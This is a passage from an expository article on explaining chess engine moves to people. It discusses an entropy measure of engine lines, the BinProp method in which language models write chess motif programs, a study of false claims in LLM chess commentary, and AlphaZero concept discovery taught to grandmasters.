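Each ply adds between 0 bits, for an obvious choice, and 1 bit, for a toss-up. Barthelemy uses lines of eight plies, so the total lies between 0 and 8 bits.

For an expert with D = 10 and a gap of 100 centipawns at every ply, e^(−10) is about 0.000045, so each ply adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit and the total over eight plies is almost 0. With gaps of 5 centipawns, e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, so the chance of finding the best move is 1/1.607, or 62%. Each ply then adds 0.68 bits. Over eight plies, the total is about 5.5 bits, and the chance of finding every best move is 2.3%.

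The next table repeats the calculation with the values of D that Barthelemy chose for three levels of player.

| Gap at every ply | Expert (D = 10) | Intermediate (D = 50) | Beginner (D = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 centipawns | 0.0 bits | 1.5 bits | 3.6 bits |
| 30 centipawns | 0.6 bits | 5.0 bits | 6.4 bits |
| 5 centipawns | 5.5 bits | 7.4 bits | 7.7 bits |

Barthelemy treats 4 bits, or sixteen equally likely outcomes, as roughly the most a person can manage. If all eight gaps are equal, a line exceeds this limit for an expert when each gap is smaller than about 9 centipawns, and for a beginner when each is smaller than 88.

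### A hundred games from Samarkand

Barthelemy applied the measure to 100 games from the World Rapid Championship, played in Samarkand in December 2023. He evaluated the roughly 9,500 positions in these games with Stockfish 16 at depths of 20 to 30. About 64% of the positions were within 100 centipawns of equality, which corresponds to winning chances for White between 41% and 59% by the Lichess formula.

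With the expert's D, average entropy began at around 4 bits, fell in the middlegame and rose again after about ply 100. The late rise is based on fewer games, because the average game lasted about 95 plies. With the beginner's D, average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout.

Barthelemy then calculated the share of lines that exceeded 4 bits at each engine score. For experts, this share peaked sharply within about 100 centipawns of equality, so they have most trouble with the kind of position that makes up nearly two-thirds of the sample. For beginners and intermediates, the share stayed high across most scores from −400 to +400. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people and should take account of the player's skill.

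### What a small gap means

These results are indirect evidence about players. Barthelemy did not measure D for anyone who played in Samarkand. He took its order of magnitude from *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) and chose the values 10, 50 and 100 himself. No beginners played these positions. The beginner's results come from putting D = 100 into the formula for the same elite games, and a larger D always gives a higher entropy.

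Barthelemy reports similar results when he varies these values, including an expert's D of up to about 30. This makes the peak near equality more credible as a property of the engine's scores, but it doesn't show that the players found those positions hard. He could have tested that by comparing the entropy with the moves they played or the time they took.

The opening gives good reason for doubt. Expert entropy is relatively high there, but Gobet and Charness point out that in standard openings the best move often comes from published analysis. A grandmaster who has memorized ten moves has almost nothing to work out, however small the gaps are.

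The 4-bit limit is also uncertain, because Barthelemy supports it with a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on how much information people can process, not with a study of chess lines.

A more basic problem is that a small gap may mean that either move will do. According to the formula, an expert facing a gap of 5 centipawns picks the second-best move 38% of the time and so loses an average of 1.9 centipawns. A line of four such moves has 5.5 bits of entropy, but the expert's choices lose only about 8 centipawns in total on average, or less than one percentage point in winning chances.

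This argument doesn't apply to beginners. With D = 100, the average loss can reach 28 centipawns a move, so the loss over four moves can exceed a pawn. High entropy may therefore be a reasonable warning for a beginner but mean very little for a grandmaster.

A small gap may also mean little for technical reasons. The formula compares only two moves, so a position with five equally good moves adds 1 bit, although choosing at random among five would take 2.3 bits. The engine's scores also shift with search depth, as Fritz's did for 36.Qb6, so a gap of 5 centipawns at depth 20 could easily reverse at depth 30.

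Still, positions that an engine scores near zero do differ in ways that matter to people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of equality. It compared the results of about nine million Lichess games with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points, and the same side tended to do better in a separate group of accounts. The disadvantaged side also spent longer thinking.

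Park acknowledges that some of this may be due to who chooses each opening, because players may know their favourite lines unusually well. Barthelemy's entropy gives a single figure for both sides, so it could not detect an imbalance between them, whatever the cause.

### Following the engine until it wins material

Some players think the difficulty of engine lines is exaggerated. The opening post of *You CAN understand the engine*, a discussion on the Lichess forum, argues that a reader who follows a line deep enough will always see the computer quickly turn an unclear advantage into a material one. On this view, a positional edge is a win of material that the reader has not reached yet.

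This is largely true. Xmask's pawn move to h5 and the case against winning Kasparov's pawns both made sense once a later move in the line showed a concrete reason for them. According to the post, a confusing line often depends on one move, without which the combination would fail.

The discussion includes an example from an unusual opening. After Black's seventh move, the pieces stand as follows, with White to play.

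| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | e1 | f7 |
| Queen | e5 | d8 |
| Rooks | a1, h1 | a8, h8 |
| Bishops | f1 | c8, f8 |
| Knight | b1 | b8 |
| Pawns | a2, b2, c2, d4, e4, f2, g2, h2 | a7, b7, c7, d7, h6, h7 |

White's queen attacks the rook on h8. Taking it at once is a mistake, because 8...Bb4+ gives check and exposes White's queen to Black's queen on d8. One contributor's engine recommended 8.Nc3 instead. The knight blocks the diagonal from b4 to White's king, so the bishop move is no longer check. If White then takes the rook and Black plays the bishop to b4, White's queen can take Black's.

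This is a good short explanation, but the position is a poor test of the claim. Black's king is exposed, a rook is under attack, and 8.Nc3 makes capturing the rook a real threat, so it isn't a quiet move. Another contributor's engine ranked the check 8.Bc4+ above it. The reason given for 8.Nc3 is still true, but it doesn't show that the move is best.

The word "always" is hard to defend in quieter positions. Stockfish's line for Deep Blue's bishop move runs for 39 plies without winning a pawn. A winning advantage must eventually lead to mate, and usually wins material first, though some proven endgame wins take hundreds of moves. A small edge in a drawn position can disappear if the opponent defends well, as many of the edges in Barthelemy's sample probably would.

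A deeper search may also produce a different line, as it did when Fritz searched 36.Qb6 for longer. A line may win a pawn in its last few plies only because the engine barely examined a defence, so the reader has to step forward through the line and run the engine again.

But even a long and accurate line covers only one sequence of replies. One contributor to the discussion objects that deep lines have too many continuations for a person to go through. The replies matter because each may give White a different kind of gain. In this invented example, White has just made a quiet move. The scores are in centipawns.

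| Black's reply | What White gains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges knights | A passed pawn that later wins a piece | +60 |
| Defends a weak pawn with a rook | An attack on the king that the rook had been guarding | +75 |
| Advances the weak pawn | The pawn | +90 |

White's move is good because White has an answer to all three of Black's replies. The engine prints the first line because that reply hurts Black least. A reader who follows it to the end will conclude that the move is good because it creates a passed pawn, but the pawn explains White's success against only that reply. If Black defends with the rook instead, no passed pawn appears, and the reader has no idea what to do.

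Some earlier cases have the same structure on a smaller scale. In Réti's 1921 study, the king's diagonal walk prepares both of White's possible gains, so one sentence covers both. In Short's game against Timman, a reader of Stockfish's line sees White win a queen, although White's plan was to mate.

Entropy also doesn't show which side has the choices, which matters to a reader playing White. Suppose White has two equally good moves at each of four turns in an eight-ply line, while Black's replies are forced. The entropy is 4 bits, but the reader needs only one line because either white move works each time. If Black has the two equal choices instead and White's moves are obvious, the entropy is still 4 bits, but the reader has to cover sixteen lines. With two such replies at each of Black's nineteen turns in a 39-ply line, there would be 524,288 lines to cover.

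A reader can test an engine's line by trying two or three sensible replies that it leaves out. If White wins the same pawn each time, the printed line is probably a fair explanation. If the gains differ, the reader can look for a feature that the continuations share, such as a knight that Black can never drive away. If they share none, the move may depend on a different answer to each reply, which no single line can show.

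## Small positional advantages in a hundred master positions

In a 2019 game against then world champion Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand advanced a pawn to d4. Stockfish would have advanced a different pawn, to c4. Press and Golubev use this choice to introduce BinProp, a method for explaining why an engine prefers one move to another. BinProp takes many continuations of each move and looks for features that appear after one move but not the other. A reader can do much the same by hand by trying several replies to an engine's move and looking for what the resulting positions share.

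Press and Golubev write each feature, or motif, as a short computer program that returns yes or no for any position. One of these programs counts attacks on the squares around each king. In a 2022 game between Carlsen and Erigaisi, White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7, and his queen on a3 attacks f8, while Black attacks nothing near White's king. Material is equal and White is not in check, so the program returns yes. A second program turns these facts into sentences, and a language model makes them easier to read.

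Anyone can run such a program on positions that its author never saw, and Press and Golubev score explanations this way. Their score is closer to a test of truth than of faithfulness, because they don't check whether a motif played any part in the engine's own calculation.

### Two moves and their continuations

The test uses 100 positions from master games. In each, exactly one of the engine's candidate moves keeps an advantage of at least 75 centipawns, and that move scores no more than 125. The alternative scores at least 75 centipawns less, between −125 and +50. By the Lichess formula, the better move gives a winning chance of 57% to 61%, and the alternative can be as little as seven percentage points worse, which is too small a loss to count as a mistake in the puzzle tests. The difference matters more in games between engines, since an advantage of 1.00 pawn on Stockfish's scale wins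 half of them.

Press and Golubev left out forced mates because the mating line already explains the move, as in Morphy's game. They also left out overwhelming advantages, which are often trivial to explain.

After each of the two moves, Stockfish plays its first choice for both sides for at least six plies, continuing until the position is quiet. A position is quiet if neither king is in check, no pawn attacks a piece, and every pawn or piece under attack has a defender. The program then branches out for up to twelve more plies, considering up to six good moves at each turn. It keeps twelve quiet positions in which the better move's advantage remains (positives) and twelve that follow the weaker move (negatives).

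All twelve positives therefore share at least their first six plies, including the opponent's first few replies, and differ only late in the continuation. If White's move gained one thing against the engine's reply and something else against another sensible reply, this test would show only the first gain.

### Why a pawn on d6 is a poor reason

In one test position, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. Black has a pawn on d6 in the positives but not in the negatives. This motif separates the two groups but explains little about why one side is better.

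Coincidences like this are easy to find because the continuations in a group share plies. Any early pawn move or exchange affects the whole group, and a language model that sees only four positives and four negatives cannot tell whether such an effect is a reason for the move.

To catch these motifs, Press and Golubev made eight "nearby negatives" for each test position. The program follows a continuation of the better move and, at a late turn, has the player with the advantage choose a weaker move and the opponent make the best reply. The resulting position differs from a positive only in its last two plies, neither of which is a capture, but the advantage is gone. The pawn still stands on d6, so the motif gives a false positive.

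The model proposes motifs from its eight positions, without access to the nearby negatives. The test then applies each motif to 24 other positions: the remaining eight positives, the remaining eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. For example, a motif that is right about all eight positives, all eight negatives and only one nearby negative has an overall accuracy of 71% (17 of 24) but scores 12.5% (one of eight).

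### How BinProp finds and chooses motifs

Before testing, BinProp builds a library of motifs using 200,000 positions from a database of strong players' games on Lichess. The player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns in half of these positions and behind by 125 to 250 in the other half.

1. A language model writes a motif as a program, with a name and a one-sentence description.
2. BinProp runs the program on all the positions. It takes the percentage of winning positions in which the motif holds and subtracts the percentage of losing ones. The difference is the motif's separation.
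3. If the separation is one percentage point or less, BinProp rejects the motif.
4. BinProp also compares the motif with those already in the library. If more than 70% of the winning positions that have the new motif also have an older one, it keeps only the motif with the larger separation.
5. The model receives the result, with examples of positions that misled a rejected motif, and tries again. It makes 100 attempts in all.

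The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, a separation of 56 percentage points. BinProp rejected a later proposal, about a surplus of pieces other than pawns, as a duplicate because the player was also ahead in material in all 10,870 winning positions where it held.

The eight language models in the study produced 192 motifs in total. These are five of the 30 from Opus 5, an Anthropic model. Several also require that the player is not behind in material.

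| Motif, for the player to move | Separation (points) |
|---|---|
| Is at least a pawn ahead | 48.4 |
| Controls more squares deep in the enemy half that no enemy pawn can ever attack again | 18.8 |
| Faces a badly placed bishop or knight and has none | 8.0 |
| Has fewer pieces tied to passive defence | 6.6 |
| Has more pins and similar pressure along lines | 1.2 |

Chess players would recognise all of these, and BinProp identified them without using an engine's internals. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

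Separation favours common ideas. BinProp would reject a motif that held in 0.9% of winning positions and in no losing ones, even though it would be a perfect sign of an advantage. If an engine's move depends on a rare idea, the library probably won't contain it.

To explain a move, BinProp checks each motif against the four positives and four negatives available to it. A motif's fit is the lower of its accuracy on the positives and its accuracy on the negatives. BinProp multiplies fit by separation and returns the three motifs with the highest products. Suppose the motif about the bad bishop or knight fits perfectly and the motif about weak squares has a fit of only 50%. The first scores 8.0 and the second 9.4, so BinProp ranks the general motif about weak squares above the one that matches this position.

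The ranking made little difference for the four models that Press and Golubev examined, since choosing at random among motifs with a fit of at least 50% did about as well. The check on fit matters a great deal. When they dropped it and ranked motifs by separation alone, the score of Qwen3.5, a model with published weights, fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

### Direct answers and discovered motifs

Each model also proposed three motifs per position without a library. The table gives both scores, averaged over the 100 positions, and a 95% interval for the gain in percentage points.

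| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 4.0 to 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 10.5 to 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | −0.4 to 8.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 8.9 to 18.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.7 to 21.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 13.2 to 20.6 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 21.0 to 27.5 |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 22.0 to 31.1 |

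BinProp improved every model's average, though for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gain could be due to the choice of positions. The intervals don't show how much a second search for motifs would have changed the result.

Most direct answers failed in the same way as the one about the pawn on d6. The answer from Fable 5, also from Anthropic, was that White's queen stands on d1 and Black's on a5. GPT-5.5's answer was that White has bishops on c1 and g2. Both answers were true of the eight positions each model was given, but they were also true of every nearby negative, and both scored zero.

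A few direct answers did much better. In one position, Opus 5 proposed the motif of a white pawn on the fifth rank or beyond with no black bishops or knights in White's half of the board, which scored 87.5%. But the eight models could propose up to 2,400 motifs in total, so a few high scores may be luck.

Tossing a coin for each board would score about 35% on average, because it would usually get a few boards right in every group. Real motifs score lower because they tend to give the same result for similar boards, and a motif that matches both the positives and the nearby negatives scores zero. A score of 29.6% therefore does not mean that the explanation is right three times in ten.

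It is less clear which part of BinProp produces the gain. In a shorter experiment with the four highest-scoring models, Press and Golubev had each model propose motifs without feedback or seeing its earlier attempts. Three of the four scored higher that way. Opus 5, for example, reached 20.7% instead of 15.3%. This is weak evidence because each condition was run only once, but it suggests that the feedback in step 5 may not be what helps. The proposals made without feedback still had to pass the tests on the large set of positions.

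### What fifteen titled players preferred

Press and Golubev also asked 15 players with master titles, none of them grandmasters, to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one direct and one from BinProp. Without knowing which method had produced each explanation, the players chose the one that better explained why one position was stronger.

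The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 answers. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so it includes an even split. When two players answered the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but there were only 71 such answers and the interval also includes 50%.

The players chose the explanation with the higher test score in 60.8% of answers, though the interval again just includes chance. Thirteen of the 15 players chose it more than half the time, which is somewhat better evidence that the score tracks something players value. However, the 15 results aren't independent, because many of the players answered the same questions.

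The players read the finished text, while the score comes from the program behind it, so a clumsy sentence could have kept them from voting for a good motif. They also judged why a position was better without having to find a move, so the study doesn't show whether BinProp's explanations would improve anyone's play.

### Why the scores are low

This is partly because the models explain badly when asked directly. Fable 5 wrote the motifs in both cases, yet it had the lowest direct score and the highest score with BinProp. It evidently had better ideas than the position of two queens but didn't produce them from eight boards. Asking for prose first instead of code made no consistent difference. Starting from a tree of engine moves, as Cui and colleagues do, didn't help Fable 5 either; it scored 2.4%.

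That can't be the whole reason, because the models average only 23.5% with BinProp. The yes/no form must account for some of the rest. For example, a good move may win the bishop pair, which is often a lasting advantage. If the player later wastes a move and lets an enemy rook in, the overall advantage disappears but both bishops are still there. The motif "has the bishop pair" is then still true of a nearby negative, which the test counts as an error, even though the bishop pair could be the true reason for the first move. A motif scores well only if it tracks who is better overall, but a true reason for a move can be outweighed later.

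A yes/no rule can also miss a change in amount, and material is the simplest example. The selection of positions doesn't exclude an advantage of one pawn, and both moves in the example with the pawn on d6 are captures. Yet Qwen3.5's motif for being ahead in material can't have averaged more than about 5%. It has the largest separation in that library, so it was always among the motifs chosen by separation alone, and those averaged 1.6% with at most three per position. Some of the better moves may still gain material in a way this motif misses. For example, "ahead in material" is false both before and after a move that takes the player from a pawn down to level.

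Models can get around the form by joining several ideas with "or". Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine ideas. One holds, roughly, if the player's own pieces are safe and the player can win something by a capture, is attacking a weak pawn, has an advanced passed pawn, or is attacking the king. Such a motif may be right about most boards without identifying the idea that matters on any of them, though BinProp records which condition was met and reports it in the text.

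Opus 5 scored nearly as well, and Press and Golubev count 20 of its 30 motifs as single ideas. In their appendix, however, another language model found at least two chess concepts in 76% of the combined motifs of Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would leave Opus 5 with at most 12 single-idea motifs. How well simple motifs can score therefore depends on what counts as a single idea.

Results from other games suggest that the form is not hopeless. Press and Golubev ran the same eight models on Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and draughts. These are the averages over the models.

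| Game | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 7.9% | 23.5% |
| Go | 15.2% | 27.6% |
| Shogi | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| Draughts | 35.3% | 43.9% |

Draughts has only two kinds of piece, so there may be fewer considerations to outweigh any one motif. The comparison is rough because each game has its own engine and its own threshold for an advantage. But the same models do much better with yes/no rules in draughts, so those rules are probably not the only obstacle in chess.

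Many of these advantages may be impossible to explain in words. The best evidence against this would be a score showing that good motifs exist but BinProp fails to choose them. Press and Golubev calculated a similar score using an "oracle", a selector that is given the right answers. For each position, it takes the best of the motifs that BinProp chose for all eight models. This raises the average to 66.0%, more than double the best single model's score. Press and Golubev conclude that better selection or better motifs could improve the results.

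Much of that rise may come from choosing the best motif after seeing the results. With eight models and three motifs each, the oracle can choose from up to 24 motifs per position, and the best of 24 coin-tossing rules would average about 60%. If each rule instead gave the same random answer for every board in a group, it would have a one in eight chance of being perfect, and at least one of the 24 would be perfect in 96% of positions. The models' motifs overlap, so there are fewer than 24 separate attempts, but 66% still doesn't show that a good explanation was available in two-thirds of the positions.

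The low scores also do not show that the advantages cannot be explained in words. Press and Golubev did not score grandmasters' explanations of these 100 positions. If grandmasters also scored around 25%, the test or the positions would be the likely cause. If they scored 80%, the advantages could be put into words, and the models would be bad at doing so.

A combination of motifs may match the engine's judgment better than any single motif. Press and Golubev drew sets of ten motifs, gave each motif a weight and used the total to choose between continuations. Sets with higher test scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). This resembles Shannon's evaluation, in which every term has a name. A player could read the ten terms and their weights, but the reason for a move would be their total, and not necessarily any single term.

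### Matthew Sadler's engine games

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, co-author of a book on AlphaZero's games, also looks for what many continuations have in common. In a 2022 interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, he says he runs many engine games from a position, trying different scenarios, and works out from them what the position requires, such as exchanging queens or rooks.

He developed this approach because he found the available tools lacking. He says they flag clear tactical blunders very well, which is enough for very weak players. In quieter positions, engines can bring out the key points but "never the actual key point itself". His example is DecodeChess, a website that puts Stockfish's analysis into words. It gives a user one very good insight along with about fifty irrelevant ones.

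The interview predates all the language models discussed here, so it isn't evidence about them. BinProp has a similar difficulty, though. It can produce a library of sensible ideas, but its ranking does no better than chance at choosing among the ones that fit. Sadler makes that choice himself, using a grandmaster's knowledge of which differences usually matter.

His method also keeps the order of events. A BinProp motif describes one board at a time, at most 26 plies after the starting position. It can show that the queens are off the board, but not that White should exchange them before advancing a pawn. Full games show both the plan and whether it led to a win.

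On the other hand, nobody has tested Sadler's conclusions on new games as Press and Golubev tested theirs. A grandmaster who reads many engine games could also settle on a pattern that is there by accident. This is simple to check with an engine. If the key point is to exchange queens, White's results should get worse in a new set of engine games where White has to keep them on. Unlike a nearby negative, this test changes only the feature in question.

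Sadler doubts that an engine's search can ever explain its moves, because it is "way too deep". He expects more from an engine's evaluation, provided the evaluation is strong. Older versions of Stockfish evaluated positions using named terms, but he says that much of the initial evaluation was wrong and the search corrected it. Listing those terms would therefore have given readable reasons for judgments that the search then reversed. He thought Leela's network was more promising because it played at about the level of a strong International Master, the title below grandmaster, without looking ahead at all.

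### True statements and expert ideas

A motif can generalise well even if the sentences accompanying it make false claims about the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in six language models' comments on 325 moves, written for an intermediate player. Its method, ACT-Eval, splits each comment into small claims, such as "the queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4". GPT-5.4 checks these claims with chess tools that list attacked squares, play out variations and query Stockfish.

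For 125 of the moves, the researchers also had expert notes from a classic textbook and from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates Tournament. They divided these notes into separate ideas and counted how many appeared in each comment. Four of the models wrote comments both with and without the tools.

| Model | False claims, without tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, without tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
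|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The tools more than halved GPT-5.4's false claims but did not improve its coverage of expert ideas. Coverage did rise by 13 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 27 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so getting the facts right may help some models find the point of a move. Even with the tools, every model missed at least about two-fifths of the ideas.

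The true coverage is probably higher. On a sample of comments, the judge counted 33% of the ideas as covered, while two strong club players counted 41% and 47%. A comment also gets no credit for a sound idea that the annotator didn't mention.

A comment can be true and still miss the main idea. In one position, Black gives check with the queen on h4, and White's king has to go to g1 because the only other legal move allows mate. Black then plays his rook from g5 to g2, capturing a bishop with check and opening the diagonal from h4 to White's undefended queen on e7. One comment describes a strong attack on the exposed king. Hebbar and colleagues consider its claims defensible, but it scores zero for coverage because it omits the rook move. That is a little harsh, since the comment does include the fact that White's other reply allows mate, but the idea it leaves out takes only a few forcing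 moves.

Language models without such tools are unreliable judges of these comments. In a sample of 500 comments, ACT-Eval found 264 in which at least half the claims were false. An earlier method, in which a language model marks comments after reading the engine's analysis and a reference comment, rated 39.8% of those 264 as highly relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol also had engine lines in view when it marked QUEEN's explanations, so there is reason for caution about those marks.

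Hebbar and colleagues don't report coverage separately for tactical and strategic ideas, so we can't tell from their results whether the missing ideas are mostly strategic. They do classify the errors, and find that models with tools seldom misplace a piece or suggest an illegal move. The remaining errors are mainly tactical, such as threats that don't work and overlooked defences.

This doesn't mean that the models' strategic statements are more reliable, because ACT-Eval leaves purely strategic claims, which the tools can't verify, out of its count of facts. A comment on a quiet move may consist largely of such claims, such as that a piece is on its best square or that White has the initiative. BinProp's programs can make some of them checkable. One program, for example, measures "pressure" by counting the attacked squares around the king. But whoever writes the program has to decide what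 counts as pressure, and a player may mean something else by the word.

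## AlphaZero's Qc1 and four grandmasters

BinProp's motifs are described in words, but a program that taught itself chess may rely on ideas that nobody has named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's network. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters by showing them example positions without describing the ideas.

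### A retreat from the attack

In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would take on h5 with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead plays a quiet move, 37.Qc1, and Schut and colleagues explain that White plans to regroup the pieces on the queenside (the a- to d-files). They admit that this looks wrong, because it eases the pressure on Black's king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare. By AlphaZero's calculations, however, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

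In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues gave a fifteen-ply line, from 37.Qc1 to 44.Nb3, that ends with the comment "White is better". The line agrees with the stated plan, since White's queen is heading for c4 and the last move brings a knight to b3. It also gives 37.Qc1 a purpose, since c1 is presumably a stop on the way to c4.

The sentence about regrouping leaves out most of what a player would want to know, including what White will attack on the queenside. The line ends with a knight move that captures nothing and gives no check, so the reader still has to judge the final position.

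The sentence about regrouping also doesn't explain why White shouldn't take on h5 with the rook, a move that one of the grandmasters in the study chose. In Deep Blue's game, Black's push of the e-pawn gave a concrete reason for not winning the pawns. Without a similar reason here, a reader could accept that White's plan is sensible and still think the attack is stronger.

A player also couldn't apply the sentence to other positions, because many queen moves regroup the pieces and the sentence doesn't specify when to abandon an attack. Schut and colleagues call the underlying concept, roughly, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and this label does seem to oversimplify.

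### Finding an idea without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the game's result. The search uses both to follow promising lines, returning most often to the ones that turn out well, and ends with one preferred line and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues look inside the network for what distinguishes the preferred line from the rejected ones.

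For each position, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers look for weights that score the preferred line higher than the rejected line at every ply.

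Here is an invented example with only three activations per position.

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, first ply | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rejected line, first ply | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Preferred line, second ply | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rejected line, second ply | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The weights (1, 0, 0) work because they give the preferred line scores of 2 and 3 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 1. The weights (3, −1, 0) also work, but the researchers choose the weights whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This leaves most weights at zero, which keeps the concept simple.

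A plan may also be good because it prevents something. In that case, the researchers reverse the comparison and require the concept to be weaker in the preferred line. They leave out pairs of lines that have similar evaluations and that the search visited about equally often, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off at later points in the preferred line, so each concept has to account for several choices in a row.

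A vector can satisfy these conditions by coincidence, without representing a meaningful idea. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, so it's easy to find weights that fit a few lines. BinProp's pawn on d6 was the same kind of coincidence. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, so they filtered the vectors.

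### Two filters

The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept. The researchers collect positions in which the concept's vector again separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. Their student is an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chooses the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train it on some of the positions and test it on the rest.

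The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of the concept's positions, the student played them as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Training on the concept's positions also improved its play on random test positions more than training on random positions did, so it learned something about chess in general as well as the concept.

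The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions in the activations from each set. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games.

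The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

"Novel" here means only that a pattern in AlphaZero's activations is better represented in its own games than in those of grandmasters. A grandmaster might still know the idea well but seldom get the chance to use it, or might see it and reject it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since any complex idea in chess resembles some known one.

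The researchers had also selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, to exclude anything the program had learned early. That gap gives the stronger version an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one, so the weaker version's move can't usually have been a blunder.

### Examples in place of words

Schut and colleagues give two reasons for not describing the concepts to the grandmasters. Their method produces a vector and no text, so someone would have to write the description. Any description would also use words for existing ideas, whereas a new concept may need a new term. Chess teachers often set puzzles on a theme and let students work out the idea, so the researchers did the same, but without naming the theme.

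The paper does describe some of the concepts for its readers, and two puzzles for a single concept show how hard this is. In the first, a grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, and after 9...h6 it retreats the bishop to e3 anyway. This reaches the same position as 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black has had an extra move and used it to advance the h-pawn.

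The extra move hurts Black in this line:

10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

Black's twelfth move uncovers a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight and gives up the queen. From move 11 on, White loses a queen and a knight and captures two knights, a bishop and a pawn, a net loss of two pawns by Shannon's values. Schut and colleagues say White is nevertheless better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and that White would be lost if that pawn were still on h7.

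This is a good explanation of 9.Bg5. It compares two positions that differ by one pawn move, and anyone can check both with an engine. But the grandmaster may have known the idea and missed 9.Bg5 by overlooking a later move. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post about the preprint, argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position but miss a critical move somewhere in the variations. Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, but to justify it here, a player has to find 13.hxg4. That move is the ninth ply, about as deep as the longest lines that Gobet's Swiss masters calculated. The post also gives a simpler reason for including ...h6, that it weakens Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn.

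In the second puzzle, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2. Its line continues for 23 plies and includes 26.b4, which sacrifices a pawn in front of White's king on b1. By the end, White has given up three pawns and a knight and made only two captures. The verdict is again that White is better, but few readers could confirm that from the line.

The grandmaster who studied this puzzle still explained the move quite well after seeing AlphaZero's line, saying that it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White advances the b-pawn later. These reasons, given in ordinary words, explain the move better than the researchers' description of the whole concept as using tactical motifs to achieve strategic and preventive goals.

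So an expert can explain an individual move in words even if the concept behind it has no name. It's much harder to say what 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 have in common, and Schut and colleagues concede that this may not be immediately clear. They also drew a graph that links the concept's vector to known concepts, including White's space and recapturing pieces, but those two descriptions would not lead anyone to either move.

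### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four participants have held a world championship title of some kind. Lichess names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't say which player got which score. Each player worked on a separate set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

1. The player solved a set of puzzles without help.
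2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They asked the players to write down their thoughts but never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player evidently includes the second phase, so each player worked on only 24 to 32 different puzzles.

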